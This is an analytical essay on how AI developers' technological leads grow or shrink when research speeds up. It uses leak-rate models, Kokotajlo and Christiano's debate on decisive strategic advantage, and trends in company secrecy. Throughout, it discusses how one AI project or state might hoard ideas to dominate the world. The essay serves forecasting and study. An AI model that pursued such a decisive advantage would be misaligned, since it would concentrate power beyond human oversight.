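# Secrecy and the spread of ideas among technological leaders when research speeds up

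## What is a technological lead, and what does it mean to hoard ideas?

A technological lead is the advantage a company or state has over its rivals because it knows how to do things they cannot yet do. The leader is the actor with the most advanced technology in a field, and a follower is a rival behind it. A leader can share a discovery or hoard it, which means using it while keeping it from rivals. Few secrets last forever, since employees talk and rivals work things out for themselves, so a leader normally loses old secrets while it gains new ones. If research became ten times faster but secrets escaped no faster than before, would the leader's private stock of knowledge grow without limit?

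The question comes from a debate about artificial intelligence. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) imagined a future like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster. He claimed that leaks and successful spying would become only a little more common, because companies and governments would still be made up of people using much the same internet. He was not very sure of this, and said new AI tools might make spying either easier or harder. A reader commenting on his 2021 *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* made the more general point that hoarding gets easier if progress speeds up while the ability to keep secrets stays roughly constant. Faster research is no longer just a supposition. According to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that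 its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, up from about zero in February.

Diffusion is the spread of knowledge, by any route, from those who have it to those who do not. The leak rate, the chance per month that a given secret reaches rivals, is a useful measure of how fast secrets spread. At a leak rate of 5% a month, a secret lasts 20 months on average, and half of a batch of secrets will have leaked after about 13.5 months. If research speeds up tenfold and the leak rate stays at 5%, the average secret still lasts 20 months, but in that time the leader makes as many discoveries as it used to make in almost 17 years.

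### Ideas and months

A lead can be measured in ideas or in time, and the two measures can give opposite results. The idea lead is the number of useful ideas the leader has and the follower lacks. The clock-time lead is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position. If the follower gains ideas at a steady rate, the clock-time lead in months equals the idea lead divided by that monthly rate.

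Suppose the leader has 130 useful ideas, and the follower has 100 of them and gains ten a month. The idea lead is 30 and the clock-time lead is three months. If everyone's research then becomes ten times faster, the follower gains 100 ideas a month and covers the missing 30 in about nine days. The leader has lost no secrets and is still 30 ideas ahead when the speed-up begins, but its clock-time lead has shrunk by nine tenths. To be three months ahead again, it would need 300 ideas that the follower lacks.

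Kokotajlo had confused the two measures in 2019, and wrote the review largely to say so. The mistake is easy to make, partly because ideas are hard to count and differ enormously in value, so observers tend to measure leads in months. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* gives a typical example. OpenAI published its language model GPT-3 in May 2020. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had a better model seven months later, but it took 23 months for Meta to produce a model as good as GPT-3 that outsiders could obtain openly. OpenAI's clock-time lead therefore depended a good deal on which follower it was compared with, and neither figure measures how many ideas separated the organisations.

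### Why an idea is harder to guard than an object

*Paul Romer* (Jones, 2019), a review of the work that won Romer a share of the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, explains that objects are rival and ideas are nonrival. While one person uses a machine, nobody else can use it, but any number of people can use calculus, or the design of a computer chip, at the same time. Economists separately call a thing excludable if its owner can keep other people from using it. Hoarding an idea means trying to make it excludable, even though it is nonrival, by keeping it secret.

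In *Thomas Jefferson to Isaac McPherson*, a letter of 1813, Jefferson compared someone who receives an idea to someone who lights a taper at another's flame without taking any light from its owner. He was arguing that inventors have no natural right of property in their inventions, but the comparison also shows why ideas are hard to hoard. Copying an idea, unlike stealing a machine, leaves nothing missing, so the leader may never find out. Even if it does, the receiver "cannot dispossess himself of it".

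Ideas can also be very small. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) at RAND, an American policy research organisation, studied how to protect algorithmic insights, meaning techniques or know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build or run. Participants in their workshop of 20 experts said that something as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Other insights are harder to leak because they are bulky, such as a complete training system that takes tens of thousands of lines of code. The researchers saw no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend.

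The same training recipe may exist at once as code, in an internal document and in its developers' memories. Securing the code doesn't stop developers from taking what they remember with them when they resign, even if they return their laptops.

### Insights, weights and tacit knowledge

Model weights are another kind of secret that AI companies have, and they behave more like an object. They are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever has them can run the model. Like ideas, weights are nonrival, since a copy works as well as the original, but they are too large to pass on in conversation. Ben Cottier (2022), in *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models*, put the weights of GPT-3 at about 350 gigabytes. A company can keep such files on a few guarded servers.

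Weights and insights also differ in what a thief can do with them. Stolen weights can be used at once, without further research, but they are only one model, which newer models will overtake. An insight gives what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a "generative advantage", because its new owner can apply it to every later model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival that had obtained this technique before its publication could have improved every language model it trained from then on, but it would still have needed the computing power, data and engineers to train them. An actor without these may have little use for a stolen insight except to sell it. The distinction is not perfectly clean, since weights can reveal some of the methods behind them.

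Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a follower one year behind in methods alone would need roughly three times the leader's computing power to match its performance.

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and that documents do not convey. *Embedded Ideas and Economic Growth* (2015), a blog essay on growth theory, gives the example of the tennis player Roger Federer. His skills are nonrival, because another player could master them without taking anything from him, but they are almost impossible to copy. After years of training, Djokovic and Nadal copied enough of them to beat him sometimes. When a technology depends on tacit knowledge, a thief who copies every document may still be unable to make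 it work, and a follower does better to hire the people who can.

### How knowledge reaches rivals

The leader may publish a method or release its code or weights. It may sell a product that rivals can study and imitate; in AI, rivals can also train their own models on the product's outputs, a practice called distillation. Insiders who aren't working for a rival may leak something, often by accident, in conversation or in a conference talk. A competitor or a state may spy on the leader, stealing ideas through human agents or hacking. Staff who move take what they know to their next employer. For example, Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper and co-led Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI in June 2026. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports his move among many others. A rival may also find the same idea through its own work, which is called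 independent rediscovery.

Cottier treats rediscovery as separate from diffusion, because nothing passes from one party to the other. For a leader trying to stay ahead, the difference hardly matters, since a rediscovered secret is worth no more than a stolen one. The leak rate therefore counts both, so even perfect security would not reduce it to zero.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Leads attract interest partly because people worry about the power they could bring. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term decisive strategic advantage for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. In *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book on the subject, Katja Grace (2014) summarises the argument that a project gains this advantage if its capability gets far enough ahead of the others', and that the size of the gap depends partly on how fast AI improves and how readily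 ideas spread. In Bostrom's historical examples, the front-runner was a few months to a few years ahead.

Kokotajlo argues that a technological lead of a few months might be enough to dominate rivals. On several occasions in the last 300 years, he claims, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had stood thirty years earlier. The best fleets of 1850, for instance, were obsolete by 1860. If progress runs ten times faster, a three-year lead should give the advantage that thirty years would have given before; if it runs a hundred times faster, about four months should be enough. Kokotajlo acknowledges that this is an argument by analogy, and it is untested, because no state in the industrial era actually got thirty years ahead of all the others.

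It also matters which kind of lead gives the leader its power. A reader of the 2021 review suggested that it must be the idea lead, and Kokotajlo answered "Maybe", calling his model "a bit janky". If so, the leader in the example above has the same 30 ideas that its rival lacks and is just as strong after the speed-up as before. But it has nine days to use them instead of three months, and taking over the world presumably takes some time, however good the technology is.

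Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that a small group could get so far ahead. In a passage he contributed to Grace's guide, he points out that new technologies usually spread, often because the inventor earns more by selling them widely, and that a small group with better technology will normally still do research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he considers conceivable but unlikely. Kokotajlo replies that the leader doesn't have to out-invent the world, because it can use everything the world publishes plus its own hoard, which nobody else can use. This seems right, but only while the hoard stays private, so the disagreement depends largely on how fast ideas leak. The two disagree less when the leader is a state, since Christiano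 accepts that a major power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily.

### From publishing to withholding

For years the leading AI companies gave away many of their methods. When OpenAI (2015) announced its founding as a non-profit, it promised that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish" and that it would share any patents with the world. Google researchers described the transformer in a public paper in 2017. Grasso (2026) recalls in *Valgono miliardi, ma non pubblicano ricerche* that Google patented part of the design, but that in practice the whole industry uses it for free. The case shows why an AI company may prefer secrecy, since disclosing an advance in AI earns very little, whereas a drug company can publish a discovery and protect it with a patent.

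OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) marked a shift toward secrecy. It omitted the model's size, hardware, computing power, training data make-up and training method, citing both competition and safety. By early 2024, Anthropic was still publishing its safety research but withholding findings about capabilities for competitive reasons, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*, which described Meta as the lone outlier. DeepMind followed in 2025 with tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers. According to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*, a DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper now.

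Attempts to measure this also suggest secrecy, though the evidence is limited. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data and computing power were among the most opaque subjects. The 2025 edition also added new indicators and companies, so some of the fall may come from a harder test. Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* reports a count by the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and colleagues, which found that 166 of 317 AI companies worth over a billion dollars had never led a research paper. That is weaker evidence of secrecy than it looks, because a company without a paper may have made no discovery, and many companies now announce results in blog posts.

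Researchers outside companies also face pressure to keep their ideas secret. In September 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao warned that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a huge AI-powered effort to solve it first, so researchers may stop sharing promising directions at all (quoted in Willison, 2026).

Companies still release a good deal of their work. Grasso notes that Chinese companies publish more consistently than American ones. One of them, Moonshot AI, released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in 2026. A leader that publishes nothing can read and use all of this work, and so can its followers. The in-house share is the part of the leader's progress that comes from its own unshared discoveries. Only that part can widen its lead over a follower who reads the same papers.

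## Does a lead grow or shrink when research speeds up?

In 2019 Kokotajlo argued that a leader could keep its lead, and perhaps lengthen it, through years of very fast research, because secrets would not escape much faster than before. He withdrew the argument in January 2021, having realised that faster research shortens leads measured in time. But he did not withdraw the point about secrets, which would still tend to lengthen a lead.

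Writing on AI now often discusses the speeds he had in mind. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than ten years. The world's research effort currently grows by less than 5% a year, but the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans, so research should accelerate sharply once AI does about as much of the thinking as humans do. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) focuses on AI research, where years of advances might take only months, though it calls the evidence for this preliminary.

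### The argument of 2019

Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but ten to a hundred times faster, and thought that even in that world there was at least a 30% chance that a single AI project would become able to dominate everyone else. In this picture, many projects improve their technology gradually, trading with and stealing from one another, and no single invention puts one of them far in front. Others who held this view usually concluded that nobody would gain a decisive strategic advantage, since the other projects would always be close behind and could unite against the front-runner.

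Kokotajlo thought a thirty-year lead would once have been enough for world conquest. That lead shrinks to 3 years if progress runs ten times faster, and to 0.3 years if it runs a hundred times faster. To make the thirty-year claim more precise, he borrowed the Elo scale from chess, on which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 stood roughly 400 points above the entire world of 1910. The comparison is less reliable than it looks, because German tanks would have needed fuel and spare parts that the industry of 1910 could hardly have supplied, and Kokotajlo said he was no historian.

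Kokotajlo used a toy model to examine whether one project could get 0.3 to 3 years ahead without inventing more than everyone else put together. In the model, each project makes discoveries at its own rate and decides whether to publish or hoard each one. Suppose there are ten projects. The leader makes 12 discoveries a year, the other nine make 10 each, and everyone publishes half. After a year, the leader knows 57 discoveries, its own 12 and the 45 that the others published. Each rival knows 56, its own 10, the 6 that the leader published and 40 from the other eight. The leader knows more than any rival, even though it made only 12 discoveries and the rivals made 90 between them. Its margin grows by one discovery every year. Kokotajlo added that the margin would grow faster if knowing more ideas helped a project to find new ones.

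This argument requires the leader's unpublished ideas to stay private. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to become only a little more common, so he thought a leader could plausibly keep its secrets that long. Even a successful theft might not help the thief quickly. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but made its first bomb four years after the United States did. Kokotajlo also argued that the pressure to earn money would not rise ten- to a hundredfold either, so investors, a parent company or a government could support a silent leader for about five years. Christiano disputed this, arguing that projects that sell their technology would outgrow one that does not.

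In the scenario Kokotajlo then sketched, the leading AI companies "go quiet" early on, hoarding their discoveries while still using everyone else's. One of them has a one-year lead, which spying, leaks and sales cut to six months midway through. He wrote that six months would by then equal 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, which assumes progress 30 to 300 times faster than in that period. If progress is ten to a hundred times faster, as in the slogan, six months equals 5 to 50 years, and it reaches his thirty-year mark only when progress is at least sixty times faster.

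### Two cars on a ramp

The *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* restates the argument in numbered steps and rejects one of them. Kokotajlo still thought that leads of 0.3 to 3 years were fairly common in technology, but he no longer thought that a project starting with such a lead had a reasonable chance of keeping it for a few years while everything accelerated. He had listed several things that might lengthen the lead, such as lobbying for rules that hold back competitors, or the talent and investment that a known leader attracts. He had also listed things that might shorten it, namely the loss of income from not selling, leaks, and spies. He had left out what he now considered a big factor, which is that leads shorten automatically as general progress speeds up.

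He explained it with two identical cars that accelerate one after the other up a ramp onto a motorway. If one car enters the ramp three seconds before the other, it will still be three seconds ahead on the motorway, but the distance between them will have grown from 30 metres at 10 metres a second to 90 metres at 30 metres a second. The cars stand for projects that hoard all their ideas. The leader knows more ideas, so it finds new ones faster and its idea lead grows, but the follower goes through the same acceleration a fixed time later, so the clock-time lead stays the same.

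Real projects also use ideas from others. Kokotajlo supposed that the leader finds 10% of its new ideas in-house and gets 90% from public discoveries that anyone can use. In that case, most of the leader's acceleration comes from discoveries that speed up its follower equally. Its lead grows slightly when measured in progress but shrinks dramatically when measured in time.

Suppose the leader is 36 ideas ahead and the follower gains one idea a month, so the lead in clock time is three years. Research then becomes ten times faster. The leader now gains ten ideas a month, nine that are public and one that it keeps secret, while the follower gains only the nine public ones. After a year the leader is 48 ideas ahead, but the follower will cover those 48 in a little over five months. To be three years ahead again, the leader would need 324 ideas that the follower lacks. Kokotajlo concluded that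 holding a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years during the twentieth century.

This changed his mind about how likely a decisive strategic advantage was, but he did not rule one out. He thought it would probably still be enough for one corporation to be doing about 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a speed-up lasting several years.

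The reader who replied that hoarding gets easier when research outruns leaks expected research to do so because technological progress could accelerate abruptly while other kinds of change lag behind, and many of the ways secrets spread are social. Earlier accelerations were slow enough for society to speed up along with them, but the next one might not be. Kokotajlo agreed that this lag would "definitely be a factor" and said it was roughly what he had meant in 2019. He was unsure whether it would be enough to overcome the automatic shortening, and said only that a decisive strategic advantage was "probably" more likely this time than in the past.

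### A stock that fills and drains

Both effects fit into one small model. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let *S* be the number of private ideas the leader holds, which is its idea lead. The leader makes *g* private discoveries a month, and secrets leak at the rate λ, so the stock changes each month by

*S*′ = *g* − λ*S*

It behaves like a bath with the tap running and the plug out, in which the water drains faster the deeper it gets. With a constant *g*, the stock settles at the level where leaks cancel out discoveries:

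*S* = *g*/λ

If a leader makes ten private discoveries a month and its secrets leak at a rate of one sixth a month, the average secret lasts six months and the leader's stock of secrets settles at 60 ideas. If the leader speeds up once and then keeps its new pace, the stock grows and then levels off.

For the stock to keep growing while the leak rate stays the same, output has to keep growing. If *g* grows at a continuous rate *r*, the stock tends towards

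*S* = *g*/(λ + *r*)

and grows at the rate *r* too. Suppose output doubles every three months, so that *r* is about 0.23 a month. A leader that starts with 60 ideas and ten discoveries a month will be making 160 discoveries a month after a year and will hold about 407 private ideas. That is an enormous hoard by its old standards, but it amounts to only two and a half months of current output, where the old stock amounted to six. Most of the months in which the leader was filling the bath were months of lower output.

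The clock-time lead also depends on the in-house share, *s*. The leader gains *g*/*s* ideas a month in all. The follower gets the public ones immediately and the private ones when they leak, so it is always exactly *S* ideas short. It will reach the leader's present total after a time *T*, during which the leader's own total will have grown by as many ideas as the follower still lacks at the end. With output growing at the rate *r*, this gives

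(*g*/*s*) × (e^(*rT*) − 1)/*r* = *g* × e^(*rT*)/(λ + *r*)

and solving for *T*,

*T* = −ln(1 − *s* × *r*/(λ + *r*))/*r*

As *r* approaches zero this becomes simply *s*/λ, the in-house share multiplied by the average life of a secret. With the leak rate still at one sixth a month, the clock-time leads are:

| In-house share | Steady output | Output doubling every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 months | 3.8 months |
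| 10% | 0.6 months | 0.26 months |

The bottom row corresponds to Kokotajlo's wind analogy. A leader that gets nine tenths of its ideas from the public pool is about 18 days ahead in steady conditions and about eight when research is accelerating.

Everything in the top row comes from in-house research, so there is no wind, but the lead still falls from 6 months to 3.8 because some secrets leak sooner than others. The two cars stayed three seconds apart because they represent a world in which every secret lasts equally long. Here, secrets last six months on average, but some leak within days. By the time the follower matches the leader's present total, it will still lack some of today's secrets but will have picked up some newer ones. The faster output grows, the more newer secrets there are to pick up.

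The economists Nelson and Phelps (1966) described the same two cases in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, which tries to explain why educated farmers and managers adopt new techniques sooner. In their first model, practice trails the best available knowledge by a fixed number of years, as in the example of the two cars. They found this unsatisfactory because people should adopt new techniques sooner when they have more to gain. In their second model, practice closes a fixed share of the gap each year, and the gap, as a proportion of current practice, settles at the growth rate of knowledge divided by that share.

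Suppose practice closes 10% of the gap a year. If knowledge grows by 2% a year, it ends up 20% ahead of practice, a delay of about nine years. If knowledge grows by 20% a year, it ends up 200% ahead, but the delay is only about five and a half years. Faster growth therefore makes the percentage gap ten times larger but shortens the delay. This model is mathematically the same as the leak model with an in-house share of 100%.

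Paul Krugman's 1979 model of international trade has the same form as the leak model. *Endogenous Product Cycles* (Grossman and Helpman, 1989) describes it as a rich North that invents products and a poorer South that learns to make them. If the number of products grows at the rate *g* (*r* in the leak model) and the South learns at the rate μ, the share that only the North can make settles at *g*/(*g* + μ). With both rates at 5% a year, that share is half. If invention accelerates to 50% a year and learning stays at 5%, it rises to 91%.

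### One tenfold jump

Research can also speed up in a single jump instead of doubling steadily. Suppose the leader goes from 10 private discoveries a month to 100, with all of its progress coming from its own work. The effect on its lead depends on how the leak rate changes. The leak rate might stay the same if secrets escape only through people who talk and move at their usual pace. It might rise tenfold if followers speed up as much as the leader and rediscover everything ten times sooner. With both human leaks and rediscovery, the increase would fall somewhere in between. The middle row below uses a factor of the square root of ten, about 3.2, for lack of a better estimate.

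| Leak rate after the jump | Idea lead | Months of work at the old pace | Clock-time lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 600 ideas | 60 | 6 months |
| 3.2 times higher | 190 ideas | 19 | 1.9 months |
| Ten times higher | 60 ideas | 6 | 0.6 months |

Before research sped up, the leader was ahead by 60 ideas and six months of clock time. In this model, a speed-up multiplies the idea lead by the increase in research speed and divides it by the increase in the leak rate. The clock-time lead is only divided by the increase in the leak rate. Faster research therefore helps the leader's idea lead directly, but it affects the clock-time lead only if it changes how secrets leak or where the ideas come from.

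These are long-run levels, and they take time to reach. If the leak rate is unchanged, the stock reaches only about 400 ideas after six months. The clock-time lead drops from six months to about 2.4 at the moment of the jump, because the follower is still only 60 ideas short and will soon be receiving leaks from a much larger stock. Six months later the lead is back to about 5.2 months. A leader with excellent security would thus be most exposed just after its research sped up, when it had lost much of its time advantage and had not yet built up a large stock of ideas.

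The in-house share could change as well. Kokotajlo's wind analogy has public research accelerating as much as the leader's own, which may not be true if the leader has much better AI and does not let others use it for research. Suppose the leader gets ten ideas a month, one its own and nine public, and only its own work becomes ten times faster. It now gets ten of its own and nine public ones, so its in-house share rises from 10% to 53%. If secrets still last six months on average, its lead grows from 6 ideas to 60, and from 0.6 months of clock time to 3.2. Kokotajlo's remark about 30% of research happening in one corporation also suggests that the in-house share could exceed 10%. The 10% figure seems to me the weakest part of the retraction, because it is an assumption about how widely the acceleration is shared, and the conclusion changes a good deal with it.

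### Would secrets escape faster too?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers whether the country that leads in AI could end up producing nearly all of the world's output. The objection that troubles him most is diffusion, because copying is easier than discovering and a leader may give away a great deal without meaning to. He gives the example of OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1, which included a graph of how performance rose with the computing power used in answering. The graph alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also take apart a chip, a phone or a robot. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest, but only with a large, coordinated effort to block diffusion.

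Kokotajlo returned to his 2019 argument when he objected in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*. He said that if China were progressing at a hundred times the normal speed, American engineers would still need about as long as they do now to take apart, understand and copy a Chinese product. Davidson asked why designing a technology from scratch should speed up more than designing it from clues, if very capable AI does both jobs. The two had been imagining different followers. Kokotajlo had pictured humans copying the work of superintelligent machines, and he agreed that diffusion might become almost a hundred times faster if the followers had equally good AI.

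In terms of the table, followers without comparable AI leave the leak rate nearly unchanged, and followers with equally good AI raise it by almost as much as research speeds up. A follower whose AI is six months behind falls between the two. Kokotajlo expected this case to be much closer to the first, because in *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped to write, a project six months behind still lacks AI as good as the best human researchers when the leader's algorithmic progress is a hundred times faster than normal. Davidson found it plausible that copying would be too slow in that scenario, but pointed out that followers might catch up once the leader's software progress slowed down. If they are right, the leak rate depends partly on the lead itself, because a large lead leaves followers with AI too weak to copy the leader's ideas quickly.

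The leak rate could even fall. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to replace the people who know the important secrets, so there would be no employees to gossip or resign and no jobs for human spies to take. If the average secret then lasted a year instead of six months, the leader in the table would hold 1,200 ideas and be a year ahead. Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline, but suspected that they account for only a small part of diffusion and that selling and publishing matter more.

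Followers can also decide to try harder. Krugman's model fixes the rate at which the South learns, whereas Grossman and Helpman let Southern firms spend money on copying when they expect it to be profitable. This change reverses one of Krugman's results about how the two regions' relative wages respond to the size of their workforces. Their subject is trade, but the same caution applies to the table, because 600 secret ideas are a more attractive target than 60 and rivals may spend more to get them.

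A rough estimate for AI can be compared with the invented one sixth. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that advances partly by its own research and partly by diffusion, which closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. In the version with accelerating research, that share is 10.6%, and diffusion initially supplies 81% of the follower's progress. These numbers come from fitting the model to a scenario, not from measurements. In the scenario, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded, the follower is four to eight months behind and would need about twelve months to catch a leader that stopped. Catching up takes longer than the lead suggests because diffusion slows as less remains to copy.

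### Which lead gives power?

Kokotajlo stated his rule about power in years, but it is a rule about ideas, because the shorter leads it requires at faster paces all contain the same amount of progress. If the rule is right, a leader needs a lead in ideas equal to thirty years of research at the old pace, however long the follower would take to close it.

In the leak model, the idea lead measured this way is the in-house share times the speed-up times the average life of a secret. If all progress is in-house and secrets last six months, research has to become sixty times faster for the idea lead to reach thirty years. The tenfold jump with an unchanged leak rate gives a lead of only five years. If the in-house share is 10% and secrets still last six months, a thirty-year lead takes a six hundredfold speed-up. Kokotajlo's corporation with 30% of the research would get exactly thirty years from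 a hundredfold speed-up if its secrets lasted a year. Its clock-time lead would then be 3.6 months. But if the leak rate rises as fast as research does, speeding up research doesn't increase the idea lead.

An idea lead can become overwhelming while the clock-time lead stays the same, as Forethought's growth model shows. In the model, economies grow faster the larger they are, and there is no trade or diffusion between them. If one economy starts at twice the size of another, and the smaller one needs 50 years to reach the larger one's starting size, then after 49 years the larger is about 51 times the size of the smaller, but the smaller is still exactly 50 years behind.

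The clock-time lead matters for a different reason, which is that a leader has to build something with its ideas before they give it power. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review observed that ideas turn into capability unusually easily in software, but that even an AI project must eventually gain some capability outside software to be a strategic threat. Factories and weapons take time to build. If that time does not shrink as fast as research time does, a leader may have 600 secret ideas, but many of them may reach its rival before it has built anything with them. The leader can still keep an advantage if it goes on inventing, because it will have new secrets by then. The risk is greatest when its advantage rests on one particular idea.

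### Ideas of unequal value

The model counts every idea as one, so a minor coding trick counts as much as the transformer. This matters because longer-lasting secrets accumulate. Suppose five of the leader's ten monthly discoveries stay secret for two months on average and the other five for ten. The stock is still 60 ideas, but 50 of them are the longer-lasting kind. If rivals search hardest for the most valuable ideas, those will spread soonest and the leader will be left with a large stock of minor ones. If the leader guards its best ideas more carefully, the opposite will happen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong correlation between an idea's value and how easy it is to defend, which gives little reason to expect either outcome.

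Ideas also tend to get harder to find. The commenter on the *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* who made the point about software also suggested that each new capability brings a burst of easy discoveries and then a slowdown, and that different actors will be at different points in different fields. Progress would then come in jumps, and a leader might be slightly ahead in many fields or far ahead in one. Kokotajlo believed that ideas get harder to find but had not modelled this, and thought it probably did not contradict his argument. In the leak model, ten times as much research may therefore produce fewer than ten times as many discoveries. If output later falls back while the leak rate stays high, the leader's stock of secret ideas shrinks.

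On the other hand, private ideas may help the leader find more, as Kokotajlo suggested in 2019. If the leader makes ten discoveries a month without their help, and each stays secret for six months on average, its stock of private ideas settles at 60. If each secret also leads to one further private discovery a year, the stock settles at 120. If each leads to more than two a year, new secrets appear faster than old ones leak, and the stock grows without limit, at least until ideas become too hard to find.

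## Can a leader afford to keep its discoveries to itself?

The leak model takes the leader's output of discoveries as given, but research costs money, and a leader that keeps everything to itself has nothing to sell. Christiano raised this objection in the comments on Kokotajlo's 2019 essay. An AI project has to buy chips, energy, data and software from the rest of the economy. Its competitors sell what they invent and spend the proceeds on inventing more. A project that refuses to sell has less to spend than they do, so before long it should have fewer discoveries, including private ones.

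In Kokotajlo's toy model, projects shared only what they published, but real companies also pay to use one another's private technology. Christiano thought his objection would hold even if every idea were public, because a project would still need physical capital. He also thought that progress in AI came mostly from computing power, energy, data and other software, rather than from a few gifted people talking to one another. He expected these inputs to matter even more as AI became a larger part of the economy. If he was right, a secret is worth little to a project that can't afford to use it on a large scale.

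### Living on other people's money

Kokotajlo accepted that a hoarder would lose in the long run, but he thought a few years of hoarding might be enough. DeepMind was then losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. He expected a project that seemed only a few years from human-level AI to find rich investors willing to wait. Militaries routinely hoard technology, and so do some companies in very competitive industries.

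The fast growth in Kokotajlo's scenario also makes waiting more expensive for investors. If AI makes the whole economy boom, those who could afford the leading project one year may be poor three years later compared with people who put their money into companies that sell products. Kokotajlo came to accept this, writing that a project that hoards its discoveries might still be ahead of everyone else in knowledge, but its lead would shrink along with its share of the funding. The problem is smaller if AI research speeds up well before the rest of the economy does, since investors then have less time to fall behind.

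The leak model roughly estimates how long a hoarder could stay ahead. Suppose two companies each hold 60 secrets, make ten private discoveries a month and lose their secrets at a rate of one sixth a month. One stops selling, and investors keep its budget level, so it stays at 60. The other sells, which doubles its research budget every year but triples its leak rate to one half a month. If discoveries rise in proportion to spending, the seller's stock drops below 30 within six months, then recovers and passes 60 after about 21 months. If discoveries rise only with the square root of spending, it passes 60 after about 40 months. With these invented numbers, Kokotajlo's "few years" is about right, but only because selling makes this company's secrets leak so much faster.

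Kokotajlo also doubted that rivals could unite to hold back a leader that hoarded its discoveries. They would have to keep their own inventions secret, or the leader would go on using their work as well as its own. But a large coalition contains many people who might leak or sell its secrets, while the leader has only its own staff to watch. To prevent leaks, the coalition would have to put a few people in charge, and he thought such a coalition would be as hard to form as an alliance of the second to tenth strongest states against the strongest.

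Christiano thought the rivals would simply be the rest of the economy, trading with one another without a special alliance while each company kept its own methods private. The leader could pay to use their technology like anyone else, but it would need an income to do so. He also thought that cutting oneself off seldom gives enough protection from spies to make up for the lost trade. He seems to have the better argument on this point, at least where companies sell services, because customers don't usually learn how a service works by buying it.

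### Selling the use and keeping the method

A leader can keep a discovery secret and still earn money from it. Kokotajlo credited Wei Dai, another participant in the exchange, with the point that companies will sell the use of a technology whenever they can do so without revealing how to make it. Google, for example, lets anyone use its search engine and charges advertisers for the audience, but keeps its ranking methods secret. An AI company could likewise sell its software's answers without releasing the software, and forbid customers to use the answers for AI research.

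Selling AI through an online interface works much like this. The customer sends a request, the model runs on servers that the company controls or rents, and the customer receives only the answer, not the weights or the training methods. This has been a very good business. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026), nearly 12,000 organisations were each paying Anthropic $100,000 or more a year, up from fewer than 1,000 a year earlier.

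In the example above, a seller whose leak rate rose only to one quarter a month would overtake the hoarder in about ten months. If selling did not affect its leak rate, the seller would be ahead from the start. A company that can sell in this way has little reason to go quiet for lack of money.

A leader that keeps its discoveries secret can still lose some of its advantage. Rivals can distil its models, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) lists the revenue from such distillation among the open questions about Anthropic's sales. Customers may also use the model to speed up their own AI research, which lowers the share of that research the leader does in-house even if no secret leaks. A ban on such use is hard to enforce when the same model writes all kinds of software.

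A company can limit the damage by choosing who gets each product. In November 2026 Anthropic released two variants of one model. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that one, Claude Mythos 5.2, went only to vetted organisations, through programmes for cybersecurity and biomedical research. This shows that a company can sell selectively, but it doesn't show that Anthropic did so to hold back its rivals.

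### What AI researchers expect

A model that can do AI research is a special case, because selling it also gives rivals the means to catch up. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They asked whether companies would release models that could significantly accelerate AI research. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the question, ten expected companies to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, including three who thought it would vary by company. The paper's abstract gives a different figure, with 17 of the 25 expecting companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced coding or research systems for themselves.

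The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that a released model would help competitors. Another, given in 10, was the shortage of computing power, since chips that serve customers can't run experiments at the same time. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing might do AI research that would otherwise take $1,000,000 in salaries. If that is roughly right, a company might keep a model internal even if it didn't fear leaks, because its own research would be the best use of the chips.

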